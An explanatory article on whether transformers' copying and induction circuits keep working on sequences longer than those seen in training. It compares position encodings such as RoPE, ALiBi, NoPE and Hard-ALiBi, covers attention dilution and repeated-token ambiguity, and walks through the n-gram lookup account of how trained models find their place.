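# Do copying and induction in transformers keep working on sequences longer than those seen in training?

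## What copying requires when the sequence gets longer

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (letters, words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Transformers learn to repeat text from earlier in their input, which they need to do to quote a passage or read a number out of a list. The rule for copying a string is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so a model that has learned it should show length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Trained transformers often fail to do this because of how they carry out the copying.

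### Attention and the copy task

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each position holds a vector, which at the start encodes little more than the token there. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. In the standard formulation, which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out in full, the head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at every position and divides by a constant. The results are the attention scores, or logits. The softmax function turns them into weights:

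weight on position j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a language model, a causal mask excludes later positions, so each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their output to the vectors passed to the next layer. Softmax gives every unmasked position a nonzero weight, which matters a good deal when the input is long.

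The copy task tests this machinery in isolation. In the version used in *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a string of L tokens and a separator, then must output the same string one token at a time, with each output token added to the input for the next step. At every step, the token to be copied is exactly L places behind the one the model has just read. The paper reports string-level accuracy, the share of test strings that the model reproduces without error. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would reproduce 95% of 50-token strings but only 37% of 1,000-token strings, so some decline with length is expected even if per-token accuracy stays the same.

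### The induction circuit

Transformers can copy using two attention heads in different layers, which together form an induction circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the pair as an algorithm for completing patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the algorithm predicts B. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, attends to the token just before the current one and passes on that token's identity. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, attends to a position whose previous token matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

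Given the input A B C A, the model should predict B next. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position the identity of the token before it. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query at position 4 from the token there, A, and its keys from the identities the first layer added.

| Position | Token | Identity added in the first layer | Matches the query A? |
|---|---|---|---|
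| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

Position 2 gets the highest score and therefore most of the weight. The value there encodes that position's token, B, so the head's output raises the probability of B. Once B joins the input, it becomes the query, which matches position 3 and yields C. Repeating these steps reproduces the whole string. The circuit cannot supply the first token of a copy, because the separator has no earlier occurrence in the string to match. A copying model needs an extra rule for that token, and the transformer that Jelassi and colleagues construct by hand provides one by marking the opening tokens of the string.

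Induction, which means predicting B at the end of a sequence like A B … A, takes more than one layer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A have no information in common until an earlier layer has written the first A into B's position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the size of a one-layer transformer (heads times vector dimension times bits of precision) must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. A small one-layer transformer therefore cannot perform induction on long inputs, though a small two-layer one can.

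*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), a theoretical analysis, builds the circuit with one head per layer. It finds that the previous-token head in the first layer needs only relative position, to locate the token one back, and the induction head in the second layer needs only content, to locate the matching key. Neither requirement depends on the length of the input, which is the best reason to expect the mechanism to carry over to longer sequences. However, the analysis concerns a designed circuit, and training may produce heads that mix the two kinds of information.

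### How a model represents position

Attention scores computed from token content alone would be the same whatever order the tokens were in, so most transformers use a position encoding, which adds information about each token's position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares several position encodings, four of which recur throughout the literature on copying.

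Absolute position embedding (APE) adds to each token's vector a second vector that represents the token's position in the sequence. The original transformer computes these position vectors with sine and cosine functions, which have a value at any position. GPT-3 and some other models instead learn a table of position vectors, which has no vector for positions beyond its last row.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so the attention score depends on the two tokens' positions only through the distance between them. Most open-weight language models now use RoPE.

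ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from each attention score, without changing the queries or keys. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) gives the bias as −r|i − j|, where i and j are the positions and r is a positive constant.

NoPE means no explicit encoding at all. Such a model is not blind to order, because the causal mask lets each position draw on a different number of predecessors. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a first layer can recover absolute positions from this, and that later layers can then compute relative ones. (Jelassi and colleagues add a hybrid, Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads see only the last few tokens and the rest use no position signal.)

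### Training length and context window

"Longer than in training" can mean longer than the training length, which is the length of the longest single string in the training data, or longer than the context window, which here means the longest token sequence fed to the model in training. The context window exceeds the training length when experimenters pack several strings into one sequence. Jelassi and colleagues used strings of at most 50 tokens but packed several of them, with their copies, into each training sequence, up to a window of 420 tokens.

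Suppose such a model has to copy a test string of 100 tokens. The string, separator and copy together fill a little over 200 positions, so the string is twice the training length but uses only positions that appeared in training. A string of 1,000 tokens, the longest in their tests, needs about 2,000 positions and exceeds both the length and the positions covered in training. Success on the shorter string is therefore weak evidence that the model can copy the longer one.

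Packing also makes the window much longer than the distances over which the model is trained to copy. If attention can cross the boundaries between packed strings, a head in this set-up can attend to keys up to 419 places back. But the token it should copy is never more than 50 places back, and everything farther away belongs to another string. The 100-token test therefore requires the head to attend to a distance from which it never had to copy during training.

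### Positions and distances outside training

Copying can fail on longer sequences for at least five reasons: positions not seen in training, distances between tokens not seen in training, attention spread over more tokens, ambiguous matches and limited memory. These problems need different remedies, and several may contribute to the same drop in accuracy.

The simplest case is a position the model never saw in training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to fetch the token a fixed number of places back. Fetching the token one place back is what a previous-token head does. With RoPE, accuracy on this task was still 83% on sequences of 48 tokens. With learned absolute position vectors, it was perfect inside the training range but about 7% outside it, where guessing would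 give 5%.

The vector for position 17 is never used during training, so gradient descent never adjusts it to the task. It keeps its random starting value, or decays towards zero if the training procedure shrinks unused parameters. Singh and colleagues tried stretching the trained table of position vectors over more positions and reusing its last row, but neither helped. They note that drawing position numbers at random from a larger range during training is known to restore length generalisation, since it trains the missing vectors. Their experiments are tiny and involve no content matching, but the argument about gradients does not depend on model size. The untrained vectors limit the model to its context window, because absolute positions count from the start of the sequence.

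Relative encodings avoid this failure but can fail in another way. A previous-token head always works at distance one, which every training sequence covers. An induction head copying a string of L tokens works at distance L, so a longer string requires a new distance. RoPE splits the query and key vectors into many pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds. Past the training window, the slowest pairs reach angles outside the training distribution and attention scores behave erratically, according to *Jet-Long* (2026). The fast pairs avoid this problem because, according to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), a pair that completes a full turn within the training length has already covered every angle.

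ALiBi's penalty is defined at any distance, but it grows in proportion to distance, at a rate r that differs between heads. In the 16-head models of Jelassi and colleagues, r ranged from about 0.004 to 0.7, so the penalty is between 0.2 and 35 at distance 50, and between 3.9 and 707 at distance 1,000. A match in content has to outweigh this penalty, which is feasible only in the heads with the smallest r.

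An ideal induction head would ignore distance, and NoPE has no explicit positional encoding to prevent this, but trained heads may not behave this way. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) examines a multi-layer RoPE model trained to copy and finds that it partly matches by local context, but that some of its attention tracks the source by position and breaks down once the copied position passes the trained range.

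### Attention dilution

Even a head that scores every token correctly can lose its focus as the input grows. Suppose n tokens compete for attention, the right one has score s, and each of the others has score s − g. The gap g measures how strongly the head prefers the right token. By the softmax formula the right token's weight is

e^s / (e^s + (n − 1)e^(s − g)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

The denominator grows with every token added. With a gap of 10, each wrong token gets less than one twenty-thousandth of the right token's weight. The wrong tokens' combined weight is nearly negligible at n = 1,000, but at n = 100,000 it is more than four fifths of the total. To keep the right token at a fixed weight p, the gap must equal ln(n − 1) + ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows like the logarithm of n.

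| Competing tokens n | Weight on the right token when g = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.998 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 12.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.5 |

Real scores are less uniform than this. Singh and colleagues show that the formula still gives a lower bound if g is the smallest gap between the right token and any competitor. In their trained heads, the inverse of the right token's weight rose roughly linearly with length, as the formula predicts. Dilution is therefore gradual, unlike the collapse at the first untrained position.

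The gap in attention scores that copying requires grows only logarithmically with sequence length, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still calls this a steep requirement. Training on short strings does little to make the gap larger than those strings need, and fixed weights limit it in any case. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) derives the limit. If the vectors entering attention have length at most 1, and the learned query and key matrices together stretch a vector by at most a factor σ, every score lies between −σ and σ. The gap therefore cannot exceed 2σ, and beyond a length of the order of e^(2σ) the head can no longer put nearly all its weight on one token.

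A diluted head may still give the right answer, and the same work cautions that dilution need not change a layer's output. For example, when copying random letters at n = 100,000 and g = 10, the wrong tokens hold 0.82 of the weight, but it is spread over 26 letters, about 0.03 for each. The right letter gets 0.18 plus its own 0.03, so a model that outputs the most probable letter can still copy correctly. Copying can fail when the wrong tokens do not average out, or when later layers depend on a full-strength signal.

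The standard remedy, which follows from the formula, is to multiply all scores by log n, as *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) does. This turns the factor e^(−g) into n^(−g), so the right token's weight tends to one whenever g is above 1. On a translation task, the change helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and was tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same lengths. The problem persists in larger models. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), for example, applies a version of the same scaling to retrieval from very large collections of documents.

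### Ambiguous matches and limited memory

The dilution formula assumes that one correct token scores higher than the rest. When tokens repeat, several may tie for the highest score. A string of 50 random letters contains each letter about twice on average, and a string of 1,000 contains each about 38 times. In the longer string, an induction head that matches on one token has dozens of equally good candidates. If k positions tie, softmax gives each at most 1/k of the weight, and neither a larger gap over the remaining tokens nor the log n scaling can separate them.

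When a token has appeared more than once, the model needs a further rule to choose which occurrence to follow, and the obvious rules can give different predictions. Yang and colleagues use the string A C A B D A C D C A as an example. At the ninth token, C, there are two earlier occurrences, one followed by A and the other by D. A rule that follows the most recent occurrence predicts D, while a rule that picks the most frequent continuation finds a tie and predicts A if ties are broken alphabetically. Neither rule is right for copying in general, because the correct source is the occurrence at the corresponding place in the original string. Matching several preceding tokens instead of one removes most of the ambiguity, but a long enough string will repeat longer patterns too. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* finds such errors even on a string within the training range, where similar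 substrings compete with the correct source.

Memory limits copying mainly in the architectures that researchers compare with transformers. A transformer keeps the key and value of every token in its context, so its memory grows with the input. A fixed-state model, such as an LSTM (an older recurrent network) or Mamba (a state-space model), compresses everything it has read into a state of constant size, so it cannot store a sufficiently long random string, however well it was trained.

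## Copying 1,000 tokens after training on 50: position encodings compared

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with four position encodings to copy strings of at most 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Models with RoPE, NoPE and ALiBi lost accuracy as the strings grew, at very different rates. A model with Hard-ALiBi copied almost perfectly at every length.

Each transformer had about 160 million parameters, in 12 layers of 16 attention heads. For every example, the experimenters picked a random length and drew each letter independently from the 26 in the alphabet. They computed the training loss only on the copies, since no model could predict the random letters of the source. By the end of training, every model copied strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. In the tests, each model always output its most probable token.

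A string and its copy no longer fit in the 420-token context window once the string exceeds about 209 letters. Tests on shorter strings extend only the copying distance, while tests on longer strings also use positions not seen in training.

### RoPE, NoPE and ALiBi

RoPE's accuracy fell fastest among the transformers. NoPE and ALiBi declined more gradually and did far better than RoPE on the longer strings. (The fixed-state models in the same experiment, Mamba and an LSTM, dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length.)

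Jelassi and colleagues suggest that RoPE likely did badly because its sinusoidal functions change more sharply at new lengths than ALiBi's steady penalty does, but they report no experiment that isolates this cause, such as one that varies RoPE's rotation speeds. The explanation also fits shorter tests less well if attention crosses the boundaries between packed strings. In that case, training already covered RoPE's angles for strings of up to about 209 letters, so any errors on those strings more likely come from the untrained copying distance.

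Pretrained models also lose accuracy at lengths that fit inside their context windows. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) fine-tuned several such models to copy random strings of at most 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings but fell abruptly past a length that differed between models. The paper attributes this to a general limit on the sequences that a fixed transformer can output, whatever its prompt. But fine-tuning only on short copies could produce a similar drop, so the cause remains uncertain.

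ALiBi's gradual decline is easier to explain, because its penalty lowers the correct letter's score relative to those of nearer tokens. The table shows how far the correct letter's content score must exceed the wrong tokens' scores for a head to put 95% of its weight on that letter. It compares a NoPE head with the ALiBi head that has the weakest penalty, about 0.004 per token, and assumes that all the wrong tokens match the query equally well.

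| Situation | NoPE | ALiBi, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| End of a 50-letter copy in a full 420-token window | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| End of a 1,000-letter copy | 10.5 | 12.4 |

ALiBi's distance penalty makes the task slightly easier in training, because it suppresses the distant strings packed into the same window. At 1,000 letters it makes the task harder, because the right letter is 1,000 places back and many of the wrong ones are closer. Both effects come from a calculation about an idealised head. In the measured results, NoPE and ALiBi perform similarly and both do much better than RoPE, but these results don't show whether the penalty causes the difference between NoPE and ALiBi.

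### Hard-ALiBi

Hard-ALiBi replaces ALiBi's gradual penalty with a cut-off. When a head at position i scores an earlier position j, the encoding adds a bias to the score:

bias = 0 if j > i − m, and −∞ if j ≤ i − m

Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so the head attends only to the last m tokens, including the current one. The value of m differs between heads, and for some it is infinite, which removes the bias and makes them ordinary NoPE heads. Jelassi and colleagues tried between two and ten windowed heads per layer and got the best results with six, which left ten NoPE heads.

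These windows let a model identify the previous token without any other information about position. Suppose the current token is B and the one before it is A, and that both heads spread their attention evenly over what they can see. The head with m = 1 outputs the vector for B, and the head with m = 2 outputs the average of the vectors for A and B. Twice the second output minus the first leaves A. In the same way, a later layer can recover the token t places back from the averages over t + 1 and t tokens:

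token t places back = (t + 1) × (average over t + 1 tokens) − t × (average over t tokens)

Hard-ALiBi splits the two parts of the induction circuit between different kinds of head. Some heads look only at the last few tokens, whether the string has 50 letters or 1,000, so neither new positions nor attention dilution can affect them. The NoPE heads then search the whole input for matching content. They have no distance penalty, but their attention is still diluted as the input grows.

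With NoPE alone, the first part, finding the previous token, is harder. The proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that NoPE can recover absolute positions uses a head that attends evenly to all tokens so far. At position t, the first token in the sequence gets a weight of 1/t, from which the model can compute t. But the weights at neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart as t grows, differing by 1/2,550 at position 50 and by about 1/4,000,000 at position 2,000. A trained NoPE model may find the previous token by some other method.

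Jelassi and colleagues searched for the number of windowed heads to use in Hard-ALiBi but kept ALiBi's original slopes. The variation they report is across batches of test strings rather than training runs, and later work has found that results vary widely between training runs. Neither point makes it likely that Hard-ALiBi's 20-fold extrapolation was an accident, but small differences between the other encodings are less reliable. The test strings were also random, which suits a model that finds its place by matching the last few letters, as the Hard-ALiBi model appears to do.

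### The comparison that favoured NoPE

A year earlier, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE, ALiBi, RoPE and sinusoidal APE on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, addition and sorting. They also tested the relative bias from T5, an older Google language model. This bias adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the tokens. All distances past a threshold (128 tokens in the released T5 models) share one number.

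The models had about 107 million parameters and were trained from scratch on each task, with three random seeds and 100,000 training examples. For most tasks, training problems had lengths up to 20 and test problems up to 40, a twofold extrapolation compared with 20-fold in the later experiment.

The copy task had several variants. In one, all the input tokens were identical, so the model only had to count them. In another, the model had to replace the input tokens with a different token from the vocabulary. The variant closest to the test by Jelassi and colleagues drew tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and required the model to repeat them in order. The counting and random-token variants also had harder "2x" versions. If the vocabulary had the usual tens of thousands of tokens, few random strings of 40 tokens would contain a repeat, so matching one token would almost always find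 the right place. In the counting variant, the content of the tokens gives no clue about where to continue or when to stop.

NoPE and T5's bias ranked highest at extrapolation, both across all ten tasks and in the group that contains copying and reversing. Overall, ALiBi ranked in the middle, while RoPE and APE generalised poorly. The overall result is an average of ranks, which shows how often one encoding beat another but not by how much. Both studies found that RoPE extrapolates worse than NoPE, though their tests differ in vocabulary and length.

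Attention patterns may explain this order. On addition problems with written-out working, NoPE and T5's bias produced heads that attended to both nearby and distant tokens. ALiBi's attention stayed mostly on recent tokens, while RoPE's and APE's spread more evenly over all distances. An induction circuit needs both short- and long-range attention, so the pattern seen with NoPE and T5's bias should help with copying too. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues did not measure attention patterns on the copy task.

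NoPE's advantage has a limit, which appears in a follow-up with larger models. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on program code, with a context window of 1,024 tokens, and then gave them longer contexts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the results on files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens:

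| Context length | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,200 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 156 |
| 1,600 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 507 |
| 1,800 | 41 | 14 | 675 |
| 2,304 | 311 | 103 | 781 |

RoPE breaks down soon after the context exceeds the training window. NoPE and ALiBi work until the context is about one and a half times as long as the window, and then they also fail, though ALiBi fails less severely. A test that only doubles the length of short problems could easily miss this kind of failure. However, predicting code differs from copying because a model can often predict the next token of a program from nearby text alone.

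When the researchers fine-tuned these larger models on the original tasks, the encodings performed identically in preliminary tests. The problems were all much shorter than the 1,024-token window, so they required no extrapolation.

### Does the ranking hold in later tests?

Experiments by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) support Hard-ALiBi's lead on random strings but not a general preference for NoPE over RoPE. In *Copying Under Repetition*, they trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. One tenth of the training strings were random, one tenth consisted of a single letter, and the rest contained runs of the same letter. The table shows string-level accuracy at 1,993 letters, just inside the training range, averaged over three seeds.

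| Encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Sinusoidal APE | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |

Hard-ALiBi is still best on random letters, but NoPE is last, well behind RoPE. With long runs of one letter, ALiBi and RoPE do much better than the other encodings. These results concern lengths that the models trained on, so they do not contradict the 2024 experiment. They show how reliably a model learns long copies with each encoding, which is different from how well it extrapolates. RoPE appears to be good for learning long copies but poor for extrapolation.

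Results varied widely between seeds for some encodings. NoPE's 75% on random letters has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and RoPE's 26% on single-letter strings has a standard deviation of 37. A ranking based on one run per encoding could therefore easily change with different seeds. Results also depend on how a study combines its runs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which compares nine encodings at three model sizes, reports the longest length that any of five seeds reached for each configuration. This shows what an encoding makes possible, but not how a typical training run performs, as an average would.

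*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tests extrapolation on strings of only two symbols. The researchers trained models on lengths of 1 to 100 and compared RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and RNoPE, a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE. When the two symbols appeared in unequal proportions, the models learned to copy almost perfectly within the training range, but this did not carry over to longer strings with any of the four encodings. Short patterns recur constantly in such strings, which makes content matches ambiguous. The gradual decline of NoPE and ALiBi on random letters therefore does not hold for copying in general. The comparison did not include Hard-ALiBi.

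### Encodings built for copying

The same paper proposes an encoding called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. The model applies RoPE to the row in one half of each query and key, and to the column in the other half. If the source is on one line and the copy on another, the token to copy is always a fixed number of rows and columns away. With one-dimensional positions, its distance depends on the length of the string. The paper proves that, for this reason, no one-layer transformer with RoPE, NoPE or ALiBi can copy every string of up to five tokens made from two symbols.

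After training on lengths of up to 100, models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at up to 100 times the training length with 12 layers and up to 1,000 times with one layer. This result depends heavily on the line break. When the researchers replaced it with an asterisk, the columns no longer lined up and 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns where rows begin, still extrapolated.

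Guo and colleagues use VO-rotation, which rotates values instead of queries and keys. The model rotates each value according to its position, then rotates the head's output according to the query's position. The result encodes the distance between the query and the token it attended to. In their design, the first-layer heads attend to the marker that opens the source or the copy, so each token's representation encodes its distance from that marker. The second layer attends to the source token whose distance is one higher than the last copied letter's.

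Each first-layer head records the distance only as its remainder after division by one of 5, 7, 11 or 13. A distance of 100, for example, leaves remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 leaves the same four remainders. Training on strings of up to 2,000 letters covers every remainder many times, so a 4,000-letter string only adds new combinations of remainders that occurred in training. This avoids the untrained angles that RoPE's slowest rotations reach on long inputs.

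Two-layer models with this encoding copied perfectly at every length tested up to 2,000, in all three seeds and on all three kinds of string. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, accuracy averaged 98.0% on random strings and was slightly higher on repetitive ones. At 5,008 letters, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. A drop just past 5,005 is strong evidence that the models use the remainders, because distances that differ by 5,005 have the same remainders. The designer therefore has to choose a maximum length in advance.

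Both new encodings extend copying by letting the model find its place by position. An induction circuit finds its place by matching content, so repeated symbols cause it more trouble. The success of these encodings is therefore not evidence that induction itself extends to longer strings. Both also rely on a marker or line break to show where the copy begins, and a passage that recurs in ordinary text may not have one. The 2D-RoPE researchers have pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with their encoding, and these kept an advantage on copy tasks after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues have tested VO-rotation only on synthetic copying.

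### Randomised positions

Another remedy keeps the encoding but changes the position numbers. Randomised position training draws the numbers for each training sequence at random from a much larger range and sorts them in increasing order. A 100-token sequence might have positions 14, 37, 52 and so on, up to nearly 2,000. The model then trains on every position that a 1,000-token copy will need, without processing a sequence that long.

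This method should help most with learned absolute positions, because it trains the position vectors that would otherwise be left untrained. However, neighbouring tokens are no longer one position apart, so a previous-token head cannot rely on attending to the token at distance one. It has to attend to the closest earlier position, whose distance varies from one sequence to the next. The method also does not reduce attention dilution, since the training sequences contain no more tokens than before.

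Jelassi and colleagues cite this method, which Ruoss and colleagues published in 2023, but do not include it in their copying experiment. The comparisons by Kazemnejad and colleagues, by Guo and colleagues and in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* also omit it, so none of these studies shows whether it could match Hard-ALiBi at 1,000 letters.

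## How a transformer finds its place: lookup by n-gram

A model copying a string must find its place in the original before it can output the next token. Encodings such as 2D-RoPE supply this information through position. Hard-ALiBi's long-range heads have no position signal, yet the model that used them copied 1,000 letters after training on 50, which suggests that it finds its place by content. Jelassi and colleagues propose that it does so by looking up n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The model finds the last n tokens of its output in the original string and outputs the token that came next there. With n = 1 this is the plain induction circuit, which can lose its place whenever a token occurs twice. A larger n reduces this problem because longer runs repeat far less often.

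### The copying algorithm

Jelassi and colleagues call the procedure hash-based copying, because it turns each n-gram into a numerical code (a hash) and then compares codes. It has five steps:

1. For each token of the string after the first n, store the token together with a code for the n tokens just before it.
2. Output the first n tokens directly, since there is no complete run to look up yet.
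3. Compute the code for the last n tokens of the output.
4. Find the stored entry with the same code and output its token.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the copy is complete.

Take the string C A B A D E and n = 2. Step 1 stores four entries: C A leads to B, A B leads to A, B A leads to D, and A D leads to E. The model outputs C A directly and then looks up C A, which gives B. The last two tokens are now A B, so the next lookup gives A. Then B A gives D, and A D gives E, which completes the copy.

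With n = 1, the same string is ambiguous because A comes before both B and D. A rule that always takes the first match in the original outputs C A B A B A B and repeats A B forever. A rule that always takes the last match outputs C A D E and skips two letters.

### How two layers carry it out

In the transformer that Jelassi and colleagues construct by hand, the first layer encodes n-grams and the second matches them. The first layer gives each position a key that holds the n tokens before it, a query that holds the current token and the n − 1 before it, and a value that holds the current token. It builds the keys and queries by the Hard-ALiBi subtraction method, using heads whose windows cover the last 1, 2, …, n + 1 tokens.

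The second layer needs only one head, with no window and no position signal, to compare the current query with every key. In the example, after the model has output C A B A, the query is B A:

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Places that agree with the query B A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | none | none |
| 2 | A | incomplete | none |
| 3 | B | C A | 1 |
| 4 | A | A B | 0 |
| 5 | D | B A | 2 |
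| 6 | E | A D | 0 |

Position 5 gets the highest score, so the head outputs D. A head that matched only the latest token would score positions 3 and 5 equally. Position 4 has the right letters in the wrong order, which adds nothing to its score because the head compares the tokens place by place. The copy's own tokens are also in the context, but if no run repeats, their keys hold other runs.

For the first n output tokens, the construction marks the string's opening positions and matches them to corresponding marks on the first n steps of the copy. The windowed heads can compute these marks because the start-of-sequence token or the separator is still inside their window.

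The construction keeps the model small by representing each token as a short pattern of positive and negative numbers. For 26 letters, the vectors need only d = 7 entries, including two for the special tokens. Because the vectors are so short, different letters have partly similar ones. A perfect match scores n, and the construction guarantees only that every other position scores at most n − 1/d. With a gap of one seventh, the head would spread its attention almost evenly, so the construction multiplies all scores by a large constant. For n = 5, this raises the guaranteed gap to about 20, enough to give the right token 98% of the weight among nearly 12 million positions.

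Attention dilution is therefore no obstacle to the hand-built model, but only because its designers chose the constant with the longest string in mind.

### How long a string the lookup can copy

The paper's main theorem is that for every n, some two-layer transformer copies strings of length 2n to Dⁿ, where D is the number of different tokens, with an error rate below the chance that the string contains a repeated n-gram. The transformer's dimension grows at most in proportion to n log D. With 26 letters and n = 5, each key has 40 entries. Raising n by one adds eight entries and multiplies the maximum length by 26, so this length grows exponentially with the model's size.

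The theorem holds for any source of strings, but how useful it is depends on how often runs repeat there. For random strings, a lemma in the same paper bounds the chance:

chance of a repeated n-gram < L² × D⁻ⁿ

Two runs of n random tokens agree with probability D⁻ⁿ, and a string of length L contains fewer than L² pairs of runs. Adding up the probabilities for all the pairs shows that the chance of any pair agreeing is less than L²D⁻ⁿ. For 1,000 letters and n = 5, this bound is 1,000,000 / 11,881,376, or about 0.08. For n = 4 it is about 2.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

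The bound is loose because the number of distinct pairs is only about half of L². The table also gives estimates calculated from the actual number of pairs, assuming that separate repeats are independent.

| n | Bound for 1,000 letters | Estimated chance of a repeat in 1,000 letters | Estimated chance of a repeat in 50 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | almost 100% | 6% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 65% | 0.2% |
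| 5 | 0.08 | 4% | 0.008% |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.15% | 0.0003% |

These chances are also roughly the failure rates of a strict n-gram lookup, because the copy has to pass through both occurrences of a repeated run, and a rule that always prefers the same occurrence fails at the other.

Longer random strings need only slightly longer n-grams. By the bound, n = 6 keeps the error rate below 1% for strings of 1,000 letters, and n = 10 does so for strings of a million. Any fixed n eventually fails as strings get longer, and it fails much sooner on repetitive strings. Jelassi and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows what a transformer can represent, not that training will find the necessary weights.

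### Does a trained model copy this way?

Researchers tested their trained Hard-ALiBi model on random strings in which they had overwritten one n-gram with a copy of another. Each string therefore contained the same n-gram twice, usually followed by a different token each time. Accuracy stayed roughly the same for repeated n-grams of up to four tokens and started to drop at five.

The result suggests that the model finds its place by matching about five tokens. A model that matches five tokens can tell apart two copies of a planted four-token run, because the letter before each copy usually differs, but it cannot tell apart two copies of a five-token run. A model that kept its place by counting positions could handle planted runs of any length.

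The same paper compares the model's overall accuracy with that of perfect n-gram lookups, which copy every string that contains no repeated n-gram. The Hard-ALiBi model came close to the perfect 5-gram lookup. Its near-perfect accuracy rules out a strict lookup on four tokens, which by the estimates above would copy only about a third of 1,000-letter strings. The comparison distinguishes five tokens from six much less clearly, because those lookups would copy about 96% and 99.8% of the strings. A model that matched six tokens and made a few unrelated mistakes would have about the same accuracy as one that matched five. The evidence that the model matches five tokens rather than six comes mainly from the planted repeats.

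The training data may explain why the model matches about five tokens. On 50-letter strings, a three-token lookup fails about 6% of the time and a four-token lookup about 0.2%, while a five-token lookup almost never fails. Matching four tokens instead of three therefore improves accuracy in training, but matching more than five adds almost nothing.

The architecture may also affect the match length. The best Hard-ALiBi model had six windowed heads in each layer. If their windows covered one to six tokens, as the paper's illustration of the encoding suggests, a single layer could recover exactly the five tokens before each position. Later layers can reach further back by building on earlier ones, so this is not a strict limit. A planted-repeat test on models with different numbers of windowed heads could show whether the match length depends on the windows or the data, but the paper reports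 none.

All this evidence comes from inputs and outputs, and more than one internal circuit could produce it. One head might match all five tokens, or several heads might match shorter runs and add up their results. The trained model is also much larger than the two-layer construction, so it has many more ways to do the task. Jelassi and colleagues conclude only that the model relies on "something like 5-gram retrieval".

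The planted-repeat test also covered only Hard-ALiBi, whose design favours n-gram lookup. Transformers with other position encodings may find their place differently. For example, the RoPE model in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* partly tracked position.

### Matching several tokens in language models

Long matches are useful in random strings, but in ordinary text a single repeated word is often a good enough cue. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head allows both kinds of matching, on "the current and/or recent tokens".

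In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured how much the additional tokens matter in a small language model trained on web pages. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, including one clear previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

Path patching tests a claim about which routes through a network matter. The researchers run the model on one passage but feed the supposedly unimportant routes data from another, randomly chosen passage. If the claim is right, the model's loss on each token should not change. They report the proportion explained, where 100% means that the loss stayed the same on every token and 0% means that the claim did no better than assuming that the induction heads' input does not matter.

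The textbook account of induction, in which the previous-token head is the only first-layer head that matters, scored 28.2%. Letting the induction heads also receive the same tokens through the other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%. This version still matched one token against one token, and widening the match to the last three tokens raised the score to 55.2%.

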